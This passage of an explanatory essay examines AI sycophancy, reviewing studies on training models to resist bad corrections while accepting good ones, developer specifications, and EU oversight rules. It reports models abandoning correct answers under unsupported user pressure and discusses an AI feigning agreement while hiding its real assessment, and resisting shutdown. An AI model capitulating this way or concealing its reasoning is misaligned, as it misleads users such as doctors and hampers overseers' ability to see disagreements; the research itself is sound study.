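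An AI that always yields saves her this time but gains her nothing, however often she consults it. The objection better supports moderate yielding. Consulting an AI like GPT-5 (without reasoning) about every patient would gain her 3.6 points. An AI that never yields would gain her 5 points if she consulted it about every patient, and would still do better overall if she consulted it about at least 73% of them. We don't know whether firmness would push people's use below that level, because ratings after one short conversation don't show what people do over months.

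### Training models to yield selectively

The simplest way to reduce capitulation is to train a model to keep its answers, but this can also make it reject good corrections. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried to train models to resist bad corrections and accept good ones. They had two small language models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, the models produced several replies, some more accepting and others more resistant, and the conversation continued separately from each reply.

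The researchers gave a reply one point if its answer was correct and further points for every correct answer later in that branch. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. The higher-scoring reply sometimes resisted a wrong argument and sometimes accepted a right one. Examples of resistance were more common, so the researchers balanced the two kinds.

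Before this training, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% when a user wrote "I don't think so. Are you sure?" Afterwards it stayed at about 73%. A model that never changed its answer would also pass that test, so a second test included equal numbers of correct and incorrect challenges. On this test, average accuracy across three models rose from 48.9% to 63.9%. Because the test is balanced, this implies that the difference between how often the models accepted correct challenges and how often they accepted incorrect ones grew from about zero to 28 percentage points. Models trained only to resist challenges improved on the tests of resistance but did poorly on the balanced test.

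Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also measured team accuracy, which most studies of sycophancy don't. They paired the 70B model with a weaker one and had the two debate. Without the training, accuracy differed by 8.7 points depending on which model spoke first, because the weaker model often persuaded the stronger. After training, the order hardly mattered, and average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%. The trained models switched when they found the other answer more plausible than their own, and the other side's apparent confidence mattered less. Both debaters were AI models, so the result doesn't show how much a person would gain.

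Results from 2026 are less encouraging. Ma and colleagues trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on fact-checking questions reduced how often it yielded without good reason by 32.9 points, but also reduced how often it corrected itself after real evidence by about 50 points. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence worked better, but failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3-8B, which already seldom gave in, was the hardest to improve.

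*Resist and Update* (2026) reports that a model trained only to resist pressure withstood every kind in the test, including new phrasings, but accepted evidence only 1% of the time. A method that corrects the model's answers against a reference, without retraining, kept resistance at 92% and accepted evidence every time. The test used a limited set of phrasings, so it may not predict how the method would handle a real argument.

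Part of the conflict between resisting and correcting may come from how researchers test models. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the two behaviours were separate tendencies when models had enough space to finish reasoning before answering, but that a single tendency governed both when replies were short. This might partly explain why Shapira and colleagues found that both behaviours fell together, since their models could answer with a single letter. It can't fully explain the fall, because the reasoning versions of GPT-5 had room to think and still rejected most valid corrections from the scripted clinician.

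Instructions alone may have little effect on how often a model changes its answer. *Room to Reconsider* reports that telling the small model Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason barely affected how often it abandoned right answers (7.9% before, 7.3% after) or corrected wrong ones (13.4% before, 14.2% after).

### What developers and the law ask for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models follow a chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product, then those of the user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, gives a fuller order in which untrusted text comes last.

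This order determines whose instructions the model follows and has little to do with whose claims are true. A textbook page that the doctor pastes into the chat can't give the model instructions, but it may be stronger evidence than her unexplained opinion. OpenAI addresses claims separately under "Seek the truth together", where it tells the assistant not to say yes to everything and lets it push back politely. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* quotes OpenAI's aim for the assistant to be a "firm sounding board". But OpenAI lets developers and users override many of its guidelines, so a developer might be able to make a product more agreeable.

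Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally puts safety first when aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. This limits how Claude may act on a disagreement, but Claude doesn't have to agree and can object openly. Under the constitution, Claude should also be honest even when the truth is unwelcome.

Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 also focuses on control. The 37-page document is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code would bar models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. An AI can obey an order to stop and still report that it thinks stopping is a mistake. The ban on hidden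 reasoning arguably even counts against capitulation, because an AI that still rates malaria as more likely but tells the doctor it now agrees with her is hiding its reasoning.

An AI advisor given a good deference policy may not follow it. All four OpenAI and Anthropic models that Shapira and colleagues tested in October 2026 abandoned some correct answers when users made unsupported claims.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

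Nothing in this list requires the AI to change its assessment when a person objects. The person can override an output by deciding against it, without the AI changing it. An AI that gives in may make oversight harder, because a supervisor who reads the final answers can't see where the human and the AI disagreed. For remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces from a distance, Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

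The example shows that a human can keep final authority without making the team less accurate. The doctor who often ignores advice makes the final decision about every patient, and overrules the AI in 71% of their disagreements. She is right 80% of the time with an AI that keeps its assessment and 75% of the time with one that always gives in, though she has the same authority in both cases.
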